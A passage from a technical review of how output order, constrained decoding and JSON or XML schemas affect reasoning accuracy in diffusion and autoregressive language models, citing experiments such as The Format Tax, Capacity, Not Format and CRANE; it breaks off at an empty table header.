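With free order, the instruction to reason made the model settle more answers before most of its reasoning, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. With gating, the instruction made no clear difference. Gating corrected 59.5% of the wrong early answers under the first prompt and 16.4% of the other errors. We would expect this pattern if early commitment caused the errors, but the questions the model answers early may also differ in other ways.

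On MATH-500, LLaDA committed 73.9% of its answers early, and gating raised accuracy by 8.1 points. Part of this gain came from better use of the canvas. With a 256-position canvas, LLaDA committed 80% of its reasoning after the answer, too late to affect it, and gating added 9.3 points. With 1,024 positions, that share fell to 2% and the gain to 0.4 points. Gating made no measurable difference on two sets of programming tasks, where the answer is the whole function, so there is no short conclusion to commit first.

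### Delaying the answer on purpose

Gating changes the timing of every token. To test whether the timing of the answer alone matters, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They laid out the canvas in advance, with 280 blanks for reasoning, the words "Final answer:" and one blank for a letter.

In the first run, each model filled the canvas without constraints. In the second, the experimenters kept the answer blank until step 140, about halfway through. In the third, they instead held back one reasoning token until step 140. For each question, they chose the reasoning token that the model had committed closest in time to the answer in the first run. The median gap between the two was one step. If disturbing any early token helped, the second and third runs would have given similar results.

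| Model | Free order | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Answer delay minus reasoning delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 points |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 points |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 points |

All three differences are larger than chance would readily explain, though the two for LLaDA are modest. On Dream, delaying the answer corrected 18.0% of the answers but turned 3.6% from right to wrong. Dream had far more errors to correct, so its larger gain doesn't show that it is more prone than LLaDA to fixing its answer too early. Yeom and colleagues can't explain why Dream's accuracy was so low on this task.

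The experiment provides good evidence that committing to an answer early can lower accuracy. However, the control token matched the answer in timing but not in importance, so delaying another influential token, such as a key intermediate result, might have helped as much.

### Whether these models settle answers early or late

Yu and colleagues describe models that reason before they answer even when told to answer first, while Yeom and colleagues describe models that answer first even when told to reason first. Their measurements on MATH-500 differ less than these descriptions suggest. LLaDA's answers became visible between steps 49 and 73 of 256 (19% to 29% of the way through) in Yu and colleagues' paper, and 23% of the way through in Yeom and colleagues' paper. The much later figure of step 203 comes only from a synthetic formula that LLaDA can hardly ever solve.

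The papers also measure lateness differently. One uses the step number, and the other compares when the answer and the reasoning appear. An answer that appears at a late step can therefore be early by the second measure if the reasoning takes even longer. In Yeom and colleagues' data, answers came slightly later on harder GSM8K problems, but the share that were early relative to the reasoning rose from 4.5% on the problems with the fewest steps to 41.1% on those with the most.

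The effect of canvas length also depends on the task. A longer canvas meant fewer early answers on MATH-500, whereas Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA did better on their short formulas with 64 positions than with 256. A likely reason is that competition problems need the space, while for a short sum the extra positions only add text to predict.

Reserving a place for the answer has a large effect on when the model commits to it. On the multiple-choice task, LLaDA-8B committed to its answer 2% of the way through and Dream 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% on MATH-500. The task changed along with the layout, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of a smaller change. Among GSM8K problems that LLaDA eventually got right, adding the suffix "Answer:" raised the share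 in which the correct answer was already the top prediction by the halfway step from 24.2% to 75.8%. A form with a labelled answer field may therefore make the model settle on an answer earlier even when the field comes last, and the gains from the delay experiment may not carry over to free-form responses.

Dream's results only partly support the idea that it still tends to generate from left to right. That tendency would explain why it settled on its answer late on MATH-500, where the answer was printed last, and why it lost accuracy on GSM8K when the answer was printed first. But Dream also filled the reserved slot almost immediately, even though the slot came at the end.

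### When a later answer is better

Addition shows most clearly how the wrong order causes errors. In 2444 + 3556, the first digit of the sum is 5 or 6 depending on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through two columns of 4 + 5. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) tested an earlier version of LLaDA, without instruction training, on 200 additions in which the carry had to pass through 28 such columns. The model got 8.5% wrong when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, and none wrong when it worked from right to left, so that each carry was available in time. In some of the errors, it filled in a digit at the top of the chain with high confidence, but off by one, while lower digits that the carry had to pass through were still blank. This resembles the short lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues found in autoregressive models.

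An order that follows the logic of a task doesn't always improve accuracy. Kim and No also trained small models to mark the path through a maze. Eliminating dead ends one after another raised accuracy from 93% to 100% on mazes with very long corridors. But it lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 94.3% on mazes with corridors of at least 20 cells.

Delaying the verdict made fact-checking much less accurate. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave LLaDA 500 claims with the relevant evidence and asked for a verdict and a short justification. The model settled the verdict within the first few steps, whether the prompt put the verdict or the justification first. When Devasier blocked the verdict until half the justification was written, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 79.2%. Blocking it until 90% was written lowered accuracy to 71.9%. The model had often favoured the right verdict early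 on, then reversed it as errors accumulated in the justification. With justifications written by people, accuracy reached 97.1%. As with the photograph of the train, waiting for unreliable reasoning does little to improve on a direct answer that is usually right.

Some effects that researchers attribute to order have other causes. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) had LLaDA attempt each of a set of programming problems 1,024 times. For 21.3% of all the problems, left-to-right filling succeeded at least once and free order never did. The reverse was true of 0.6%. On a single attempt, free order was often as good or better. Their explanation is that free order postpones uncertain connectives such as "Therefore" until the text after them has already determined them, so the attempts explore fewer lines of reasoning.

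*Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (Jeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the difference to how tokens are sampled. The usual software draws a random token for every blank and then keeps the draw with the highest probability, which discards nearly all the less likely tokens. Suppose there are 128 blanks and the most likely token at each has a probability of 10%. A less likely token should come up 90% of the time, but one is kept only if all 128 draws are less likely tokens, which has a probability of 0.9¹²⁸, or about 0.00014%. Jeon and colleagues instead chose the position where the model was most confident and then drew a token there. The model still postponed uncertain words, but over many attempts it solved about as many problems as with left-to-right filling.

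### What commitment does not reveal

The network may work out a token before the step at which that token becomes permanent. In Li and colleagues' figures, the right answer can be the top prediction well before the software commits it. An answer that is committed early may also be more than a guess. Yeom and colleagues point out that after a few steps the network has already made several full passes, each of which takes in the whole question.

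Positions that are still blank also take part in the calculation. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles and prevented blank positions from exchanging information in some of the models. This lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 68.1% on Sudoku and from 96.9% to 71.5% on Zebra puzzles. The blank positions had evidently carried intermediate results that never appeared as text. This may be one reason why LLaDA did better than Qwen on ReasonOrderQA even when it had to fill in the answer first from left to right, although the two models differ in many other ways.

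Conversely, the text a diffusion model has already written can settle its answer while the answer is still blank. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, gave three diffusion models the evidence for a multiple-choice question only at step 20 of 32, when much of the response was already in place. Without further intervention, the models answered 41.3% of the questions correctly. Erasing the answer at step 24 and letting them fill it in again raised this to 55.6%, and erasing the reasoning as well raised it to 96.7%. The old reasoning had been steering the models back to the old answer. On questions without answer options, erasing the reasoning as well as the answer helped LLaDA just as much, raising its accuracy from 8% to 54%, but made almost no difference in Dream (65% and 66%).

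## Output schemas and constrained decoding

Even when a schema puts the reasoning before the answer, its syntax can affect accuracy. The model has to keep the format valid while it works on the problem, and constrained decoding changes the probability of picking each token.

### How blocking tokens changes the output

Constrained decoding gives every invalid token a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one. With p for the model's own probabilities, the rule is

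p_block(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × 1[xₜ is valid] / Zₜ

The bracket equals 1 if the format allows token xₜ at that point and 0 if it does not. Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. An alternative is to let the model write whole outputs, throw away the invalid ones and keep the others in their original proportions:

p_whole(x) = p(x) × 1[x is valid] / Z

Here Z is the total probability of all valid outputs. The two rules sound alike but can give very different results.

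Suppose a model must fill in the arrival time of the Paris train, and the field accepts only the 24-hour clock. The model begins with "5:50" 60% of the time and with "17:50" 40% of the time. After "5:50" it adds "pm" with probability 90% and stops with probability 10%. After "17:50" it always stops. The format blocks "pm", but it accepts "5:50" alone, which means ten to six in the morning. (The probabilities are invented, and each time counts as one token.)

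| Output | Model's own probability | Valid? | Blocking token by token | Keeping valid whole outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:50 pm | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5:50 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | Yes | 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13 |
| 17:50 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | Yes | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.46 ≈ 0.87 |

The model gives the right time in 94% of cases without constraints, though often in the wrong notation, and in only 40% with token-by-token blocking. The software accepts "5:50" at the first step because it does not account for the "pm" that the model would write next. At the second step, stopping is the only valid option, so the probability of stopping rises from 10% to 100%.

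In general, blocking gives a valid output x the probability p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ), where Zₜ is the total probability the model assigns to valid tokens at step t. Zₜ is small when the model puts most of its probability on invalid tokens, so blocking most inflates the outputs that the model was least likely to continue validly.

Sampling from the second distribution avoids this distortion, but *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) notes that exact sampling is intractable. Practical methods approximate it, often by drawing many samples. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the decoder causes much of the accuracy loss.

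### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON and XML. The schemas were simple, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, so their complexity could hardly explain the result.

In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, which develops structured generation software. Kurt repeated the tests on the same datasets and found that structured generation improved the results. Kurt blamed the earlier losses on prompts that were not comparable between the free-form and structured conditions. The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the objection was reasonable. Castillo's work on Gemini showed that field order could also make structured output appear to reduce performance.

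### Prompt cost and decoder cost

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They compared free-form answers with answers to a prompt that requested a format, then compared those with answers to the same prompt under constrained decoding. The first comparison measures the loss in performance from the prompt, and the second measures the additional loss from the decoder.

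Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as output formats. The reasoning tasks were competition problems from MATH-500, science questions from GPQA and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic, and some models also did open-ended writing. When the software could not parse an output, they still searched it for an answer, so a missing bracket alone did not count as an error. The table shows average accuracy on the reasoning tasks with thinking off.

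| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with format prompt, in points | Change with prompt and constrained decoding, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
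| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across the six open models, accuracy averaged 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with the format prompt, and 55.7% with both the format prompt and constrained decoding. The prompt accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss, 36 already showed it with the prompt alone.

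Lee and colleagues conclude that the decoder plays a minor part, which is true on average. But it matters more in the case developers meet most often. When the open models solved mathematics problems in JSON, their average loss grew from 6.6 points with the prompt alone to about 11 with constrained decoding.

Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. This did not improve accuracy, because the scoring already gave credit for correct answers in broken formats. Constrained decoding would compare much more favorably in an application that rejects invalid JSON.

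The scoring method can create a format tax. When a rule-based program scored the mathematics answers, the average loss was 10.1 points, but the program often failed to recognize correct answers inside Markdown or LaTeX. The loss fell to 6.6 points when Lee and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two expressions were equivalent. Older studies that relied on simple answer extraction may have overstated the tax in the same way.

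The prompt probably matters partly because it changes how much the model writes. Structured outputs were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of comparisons, with a median difference of 162 tokens across all comparisons. Models gave wrong answers in the structured version to about a quarter of the questions they answered correctly in free form. This share exceeded 40% where the format shortened or lengthened the output most. According to the computation account, shorter reasoning would lower accuracy, but that doesn't explain why much longer outputs also did badly. Some of the changes must be due to chance, because the experimenters used random sampling and drew only one response per question.

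Describing the schema more fully or adding examples to the prompt left most of the loss in place.

Asking for LaTeX also lowered five models' scores for writing quality, as judged by another language model, by 5 to 16 points out of 100. To check whether the markup caused the drop, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the judge score the plain text. The scores barely changed, so the prose had become worse.

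### Why newer models lose less

Three of the four commercial models performed no worse on average when prompted to answer in a specific format, but GPT-5-nano, the oldest of the four, did worse. Lee and colleagues cannot say whether the other three were robust because of training on structured output, other training or scale.

GPT-5.4-nano's results suggest that training affects accuracy under constrained decoding. With constrained decoding, the model kept its accuracy in JSON but lost 59 points on mathematics in XML. Its XML outputs became much shorter, and it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would proceed to solve the problem. With the same XML prompt and constraint, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, while GPT-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5.4-nano's structured output for JSON and that this training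 did not carry over to other grammars.

An experiment with open models also suggests that training can help. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for the share of its output that satisfied a schema. Its score on generating valid JSON for complicated schemas rose from 36% to 80%. When it answered in JSON, its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500 but fell from 95.9% to 90.9% on GSM8K. Ordinary training on example outputs hurt reasoning more, reducing the MATH-500 score to 63.8%. These results show that a model can become much better at JSON and keep most of its reasoning ability, but they don't measure a format tax because they include no comparison with free-form answers.

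### Long schemas and token limits

Most schemas in *The Format Tax* contained little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. Real schemas are often much longer, and some models treat their contents as additional instructions to follow while solving the problem. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, gave models correct definitions of four categories in the prompt and put the same definitions in the schema under the wrong names. The accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 100% to 73.3%. GPT-4.1 lost only about three points.

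*Capacity, Not Format* examines what happens when that second set is large. Its main schema takes 1,774 characters to describe and requires the model to restate the problem, classify it, list every known and unknown value, describe a strategy, document each step and check the result in several ways, in addition to giving the answer. A loss under this schema could come from the JSON syntax or from the extra work, so the paper adds a control prompt that requests the same content in ordinary prose under plain headings.

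The table gives accuracy on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Short step-by-step prompt | Detailed prose | Heavy JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well with the short prompt. The extra content lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8.0 points, and changing from prose to JSON lowered it by another 28.2, while Sonnet was equally accurate in all three conditions. *Capacity, Not Format* attributes the difference to spare capacity, meaning that Sonnet can solve the problems and maintain the format at once, while Haiku cannot.

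Most of Haiku's loss came from truncated responses, however. The experiment limited each response to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached that limit on 49 of the 100 problems under the heavy schema. It got 45 of those 49 wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% of responses reached the limit and accuracy rose to 84.0%. Truncation therefore accounts for about 31.5 of the 36.2 points lost, or 87%.

Haiku was especially likely to hit the limit because it writes long responses. On problems that both models solved with the short prompt, Haiku used a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

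With the longer limit, Haiku scores 84.0% in JSON, higher than the 80.7% it scored in the detailed prose control under the shorter limit. The paper does not rerun the prose version with more tokens, so its results don't show that JSON syntax still lowers Haiku's score once the model has room to finish.

GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence that syntax hurts performance. It never reached the token limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. The limit therefore doesn't explain the 19-point gap between prose and JSON. Competition between reasoning and formatting is a plausible explanation.

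Shorter schemas did much less harm. With just a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, GPT-4o 58.7% and GPT-4o-mini 58.3%, all within a few points of their scores without JSON. A schema of intermediate length lowered GPT-4o-mini to 47.1%, and the heavy one to 36.3%. Length, nesting and the number of fields all increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them matters.

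The heavy schema may affect Sonnet more than the table suggests. In later repeats of the heavy-schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original batch of that experiment. The paper attributes the fall to changes in how Anthropic served the model. But Sonnet's scores under the other prompts stayed stable, so whatever changed seems to have made the heavy schema in particular more harmful to its performance.

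The results for Claude Opus 4.7 are also suggestive at best. On 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). The loss was similar on GPQA, at four points, and the result is significant when the two benchmarks are pooled, though the paper calls that pooling exploratory. With thinking on, the model scored 94.7% on AIME in JSON.

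### Why the two papers disagree about Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gained slightly from JSON, while *Capacity, Not Format* reports a loss of 36 points. The tests differed mainly in their schemas and token limits. Lee and colleagues used a short schema and allowed 8,192 tokens per response. The 36-point loss comes from a test with a very long schema and a limit of 2,048 tokens.

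When *Capacity, Not Format* used a short schema, Haiku scored four points higher than it did with free-form output in the same experiment, which agrees with *The Format Tax*. With the long schema but an allowance of 8,192 tokens, Haiku lost less than five points. Part of that remaining loss may be because the problems were harder than the MATH-500 average. The papers therefore agree on the facts much more closely than their headline figures suggest. A developer who saw a 36-point drop would do well to check for truncated responses before removing the JSON.

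### A null result for short schemas

Earlier comparisons of output formats were criticized for using unequal prompts. To avoid this problem, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, converted a single template into JSON, XML, YAML and plain text. In each version, they asked the model for its reasoning and then an answer. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks, varied the persona in the prompt and looked for differences in accuracy that persisted across the variants. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

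The paper's 48 results come from 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each counted at both the 5% and 10% significance levels. Two comparisons showed an effect at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4. The data are therefore compatible with no effect at all, a stronger null result than one would infer from "43 of 48". The effects also went in different directions. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0% to 97.7%.

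But the format could still have an effect that these tests did not detect. GPT-4o scored about 95% or more on three of the tasks, which leaves little room for a format to make a difference. On a test of computer operations, JSON raised the score from 25% to 33%, but the difference was not significant, so that comparison could have missed a large effect. Small open models were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 cases, while the reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected.

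Most of the experiments requested the format in the prompt without enforcing it. But a further test with function calling, in which the model fills in the arguments of a software function, also found mostly no effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that a two-field schema does much harm to a capable model on moderately easy tasks. It did not test long schemas or problems near the limit of the model's ability, where *Capacity, Not Format* found the largest losses.

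### When a required format helps

Some tasks require valid syntax for a correct result. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) had models translate word problems into formulas, which a separate program then solved. If a formula contained a syntax error, the program could not run it and the answer counted as wrong. They tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters on logic problems from FOLIO and arithmetic problems from GSM-Symbolic. The table shows some of their results, each first without constrained decoding and then with it.

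| Model and task | Examples in prompt | Formulas that ran | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, logic | 0 | 7% → 60% | 2% → 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 0 | 41% → 90% | 23% → 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B, logic | 5 | 73% → 83% | 50% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, arithmetic | 0 | 59% → 100% | 29% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, arithmetic | 5 | 96% → 99% | 56% → 36% |

Constraints helped most when the model had not learned the syntax, because it was small or had seen no examples. With five examples, Gemma 2 9B had mostly learned the notation and gained almost nothing from constraints. Qwen2.5 14B already wrote runnable formulas 96% of the time, and blocking tokens lowered its score by 20 points. Raspanti and colleagues suggest that constraints distort the probabilities of a model that can already do the task. The "5:50" example shows how this could happen, since a valid output may differ from what the model would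 have written without constraints.

Schall and de Melo, in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, found a related split across 11 models. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, often did better with constrained decoding, but models further trained to follow instructions frequently did worse with it on generation tasks.

Formats sometimes raised accuracy in *The Format Tax* too, but usually because something had gone wrong in the free-form version. SmolLM3 scored below chance on the multiple-choice questions in GPQA, so limiting it to valid options raised its score without improving its reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of the logic puzzles without reasoning, and a required reasoning field prevented this. Nemotron tended to start its free-form answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. With JSON, it reasoned in sequence instead of committing early.

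GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast seem to have benefited more directly. Their accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 1 to 14 points, depending on the format, when the prompt requested a structure. Lee and colleagues read 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were real errors of reasoning. Neither model gained consistently on GPQA or mathematics. *Capacity, Not Format* reports that the JSON schema for multiple-choice questions raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points in law, where it made the model analyse each option, but lowered it by 13 points in physics. The gains may come from the content of the fields, which a template in plain prose could also supply.

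### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

A format can also prevent the model from reasoning in its output at all. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰. Transformers are the architecture behind most language models, and the theorem applies to those whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

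TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows polynomially with the input. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. The proof runs as follows:

1. A finite set of outputs has a longest member, so the model writes at most a fixed number of tokens, however long the question is.
2. Earlier work showed that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce the computation behind each token.
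3. A fixed number of these circuits placed one after another still has a fixed depth.

Suppose a traveller has a list of one-way train services and wants to know whether they lead from London to Athens, with any number of changes. This is the directed graph connectivity problem. It is complete for the complexity class NL, so a TC⁰ solution would make TC⁰ equal to NL. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are different. If they are, no model of this kind can answer correctly for every network when the format allows only "yes" or "no".

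Writing intermediate steps removes the limit. For any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that finishes in a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, there is a transformer that can imitate it by writing one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues show that this still works under constrained decoding if the grammar has the form

Gₐ → R G

where R is a stretch of reasoning and G is the original format for the answer. The final answer still satisfies G, so a program can read it as before.

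The theorem gives the computation account precise but narrow support. It concerns problems of unlimited size, so it does not predict failure on any particular question. The transformer that simulates the machine is a mathematical construction, and a trained model might never learn to do the same. Banerjee and colleagues also leave open whether the limit applies to grammars with infinitely many outputs, such as a JSON schema with a free-text reasoning field, so the theorem does not explain why GPT-4o-mini loses accuracy under a heavy schema. It also does not restrict a model that thinks first, if only the visible output is constrained.

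Leaving out the reasoning can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free form but 10% with a forced function call, and its median response shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When the function was optional, the model called it on 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o's score fell to 17% with an answer-only JSON instruction and recovered to 59% when a reasoning field was added.

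Easier tasks show the same pattern. In Lin's experiment, models sorted short workplace messages into the four categories, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. When the schema required a reasoning field before the label, accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in the models that had room to improve. GPT-4.1 went from 77.1% to 97.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 81.7% to 99.2% even with thinking on, so a thinking phase does not always make a visible reasoning field redundant. However, the experiment compared two schemas with each other, so it does not show whether either does better than free text.

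### Reasoning freely and formatting afterwards

If the format interferes with reasoning, one remedy is to apply it only after the reasoning is finished. Banerjee and colleagues turned their theorem into a decoding method, also called CRANE, that lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, such as "<<". The software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker ">>", after which the model writes freely again, so one response can contain several constrained passages. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method, in which particular trigger tokens end the free reasoning and start constrained decoding.

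On GSM-Symbolic, where the answers were algebraic expressions, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than ordinary chain of thought in all nine models tested.

| Model | Free, no reasoning | Constrained throughout | Free, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B | 37% | 38% | 43% | 46% |

Constraining the output did no harm in these models when they answered without reasoning. Free-form reasoning raised accuracy in all three, but by only two points in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where it also led to more syntax errors. That model's expressions were valid 89% of the time without reasoning, 82% with free-form reasoning and 94% with CRANE. CRANE needs access to the model's token probabilities, so users of many commercial models cannot apply it themselves.

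A simpler option is to ask for a free-form answer and then send a second request to put it into the required format. In *The Format Tax*, this significantly improved scores in 42 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and worsened them in two, compared with formatting in one pass. The average gain was 6.8 points. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3.1 32B scored 7 or 8 points higher than they did with free-form answers. Reformatting alone should not raise scores above that level, so the second request probably also let the models correct an answer or state one that the first response had left unclear.

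*Capacity, Not Format* tried both phases in a single response by instructing the model to think first and then write JSON. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it used the heavy schema from the start, and GPT-4o-mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4%. But the delayed version also used a far shorter schema, with three main fields. Haiku scored 86.0% on a short schema with steps and no delay, so the shorter schema could account for its whole improvement. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% on that schema, so delaying the format may have added about ten points.

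Thinking separates solving the task from formatting the answer without a second request. In *The Format Tax*, it raised the open models' accuracy by 9.2 points on average and nearly eliminated the format tax on reasoning tasks. Format-related remarks made up at most 3% of the sentences in the thinking, and models thought for about as long whether or not the prompt asked for a format. Thinking was riskier than a second request, because it significantly worsened results in 11 of the 72 combinations, eight of them on logic puzzles. It also failed to restore the quality of writing in LaTeX. Writing first and formatting afterwards recovered part of that loss but used roughly twice as many tokens.

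## Templates that separate facts, assumptions and conclusions

Some of the formats in the previous section helped because their fields made the model do steps it would otherwise have skipped. A user can ask for the same steps in plain prose, with a template that tells the model to list the facts, state its assumptions and only then draw a conclusion.

### What the labels mean

A "facts" field can hold statements from quite different sources. In the Paris train example, a model might write any of the following.

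| Kind of statement | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact given in the prompt | The train leaves London at 14:30. | The user is mistaken, or the model miscopies the time. |
| Fact recalled by the model | Paris is one hour ahead of London. | The model misremembers. |
| Fact looked up | The operator's website gives a journey time of 2 h 20 min. | The page is out of date or describes another train. |
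| Assumption | The train runs on time. | The train is late. |

A model generates a recalled fact in the same way as any other text, so a false one can appear under "facts" as easily as a true one. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) asked an agent (a language model that can repeatedly call tools such as file search) whether two pieces of C++ code were equivalent. One used the function has_value() and the other used IsEmpty(). The agent cited common C++ conventions, stated that the functions were opposites and concluded that the code was equivalent. In fact the functions could behave differently, and the agent still reasoned incorrectly after the researchers gave it the functions' definitions.

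Sistla and colleagues then translated such explanations into formal statements that software could check. A complete check has two parts:

- code ⇒ claims: the agent's claims are true of the code.
- claims ⇒ conclusion: the conclusion follows from the claims.

They carried out only the second part. It caught six of eight wrong verdicts on whether programs were equivalent, but it would miss a false claim that supported the verdict.

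*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to every step of a chain of thought. It splits each step into its premises, the background knowledge it relies on and its new conclusion. Software then tests whether the conclusion follows by checking that the premises and background knowledge cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. A model that wrote "Paris is two hours ahead" and concluded 18:50 would pass this test even if the time difference were wrong. LogicTrack therefore also assesses whether the premises come from the question and whether the background knowledge is acceptable.

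Correct answers often came with steps that failed these checks. On the logic problems in FOLIO, Gemini 2.5 answered 79.3% of questions correctly, but 75.6% of its steps failed. Some of these failures may reflect trouble translating a step into logic. When LogicTrack made the model rewrite the failed steps, the share that failed fell to 27.8%, but accuracy also fell slightly, to 77.6%. But on ProofWriter, another set of logic problems, the same procedure raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.3% to 79.9%.

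### A template for reasoning about code

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested a template that requires evidence for each claim, a method they call semi-formal reasoning. In their main task, an agent compared two patches, which are sets of changes to a program, and decided whether they were equivalent. Patches counted as equivalent if the program's tests gave the same results with both. The agent could search and read the code for up to 100 steps but could not run it. In condensed form, the template looks like this:

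```
Definition:      what it means for two patches to be equivalent
Premises:        what each patch changes, and what the tests check
For each test:   pass or fail with patch 1, because [trace of the code]
                 pass or fail with patch 2, because [trace of the code]
Counterexample:  a test with different results (if not equivalent)
Conclusion:      equivalent or not equivalent
```

One pair of patches came from Django, a framework for building websites. Both were supposed to print a year as two digits:

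```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give "76". With an ordinary prompt, the agent declared them equivalent because it assumed that format() was Python's built-in function. The template led the agent to look up the definition, and it found that the same file defines its own format(), which expects a date rather than a number, so Patch 1 crashes.

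Ugare and Chandra compared the two prompts on 170 deliberately difficult pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% correctly with the ordinary prompt and 88.8% with the template. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on equivalent pairs and from 78.6% to 82.9% on non-equivalent ones. These percentages imply 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs, so the template added 15 correct verdicts on equivalent pairs and only three on non-equivalent ones. Most of the gain therefore came from pairs in which, unlike the Django case, the agent using the ordinary prompt had reported a difference that did not affect the tests.

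They also tested the template on three other tasks. In the first, the agent judged 200 randomly sampled patches against a known correct patch. In the second, it looked for the faulty lines in Java programs, and a bug counted as solved if the agent's top five guesses covered every faulty region. In the third, it answered 15 questions about code, and two other models graded the answers against expert rubrics.

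| Task | Model | Ordinary prompt | Template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
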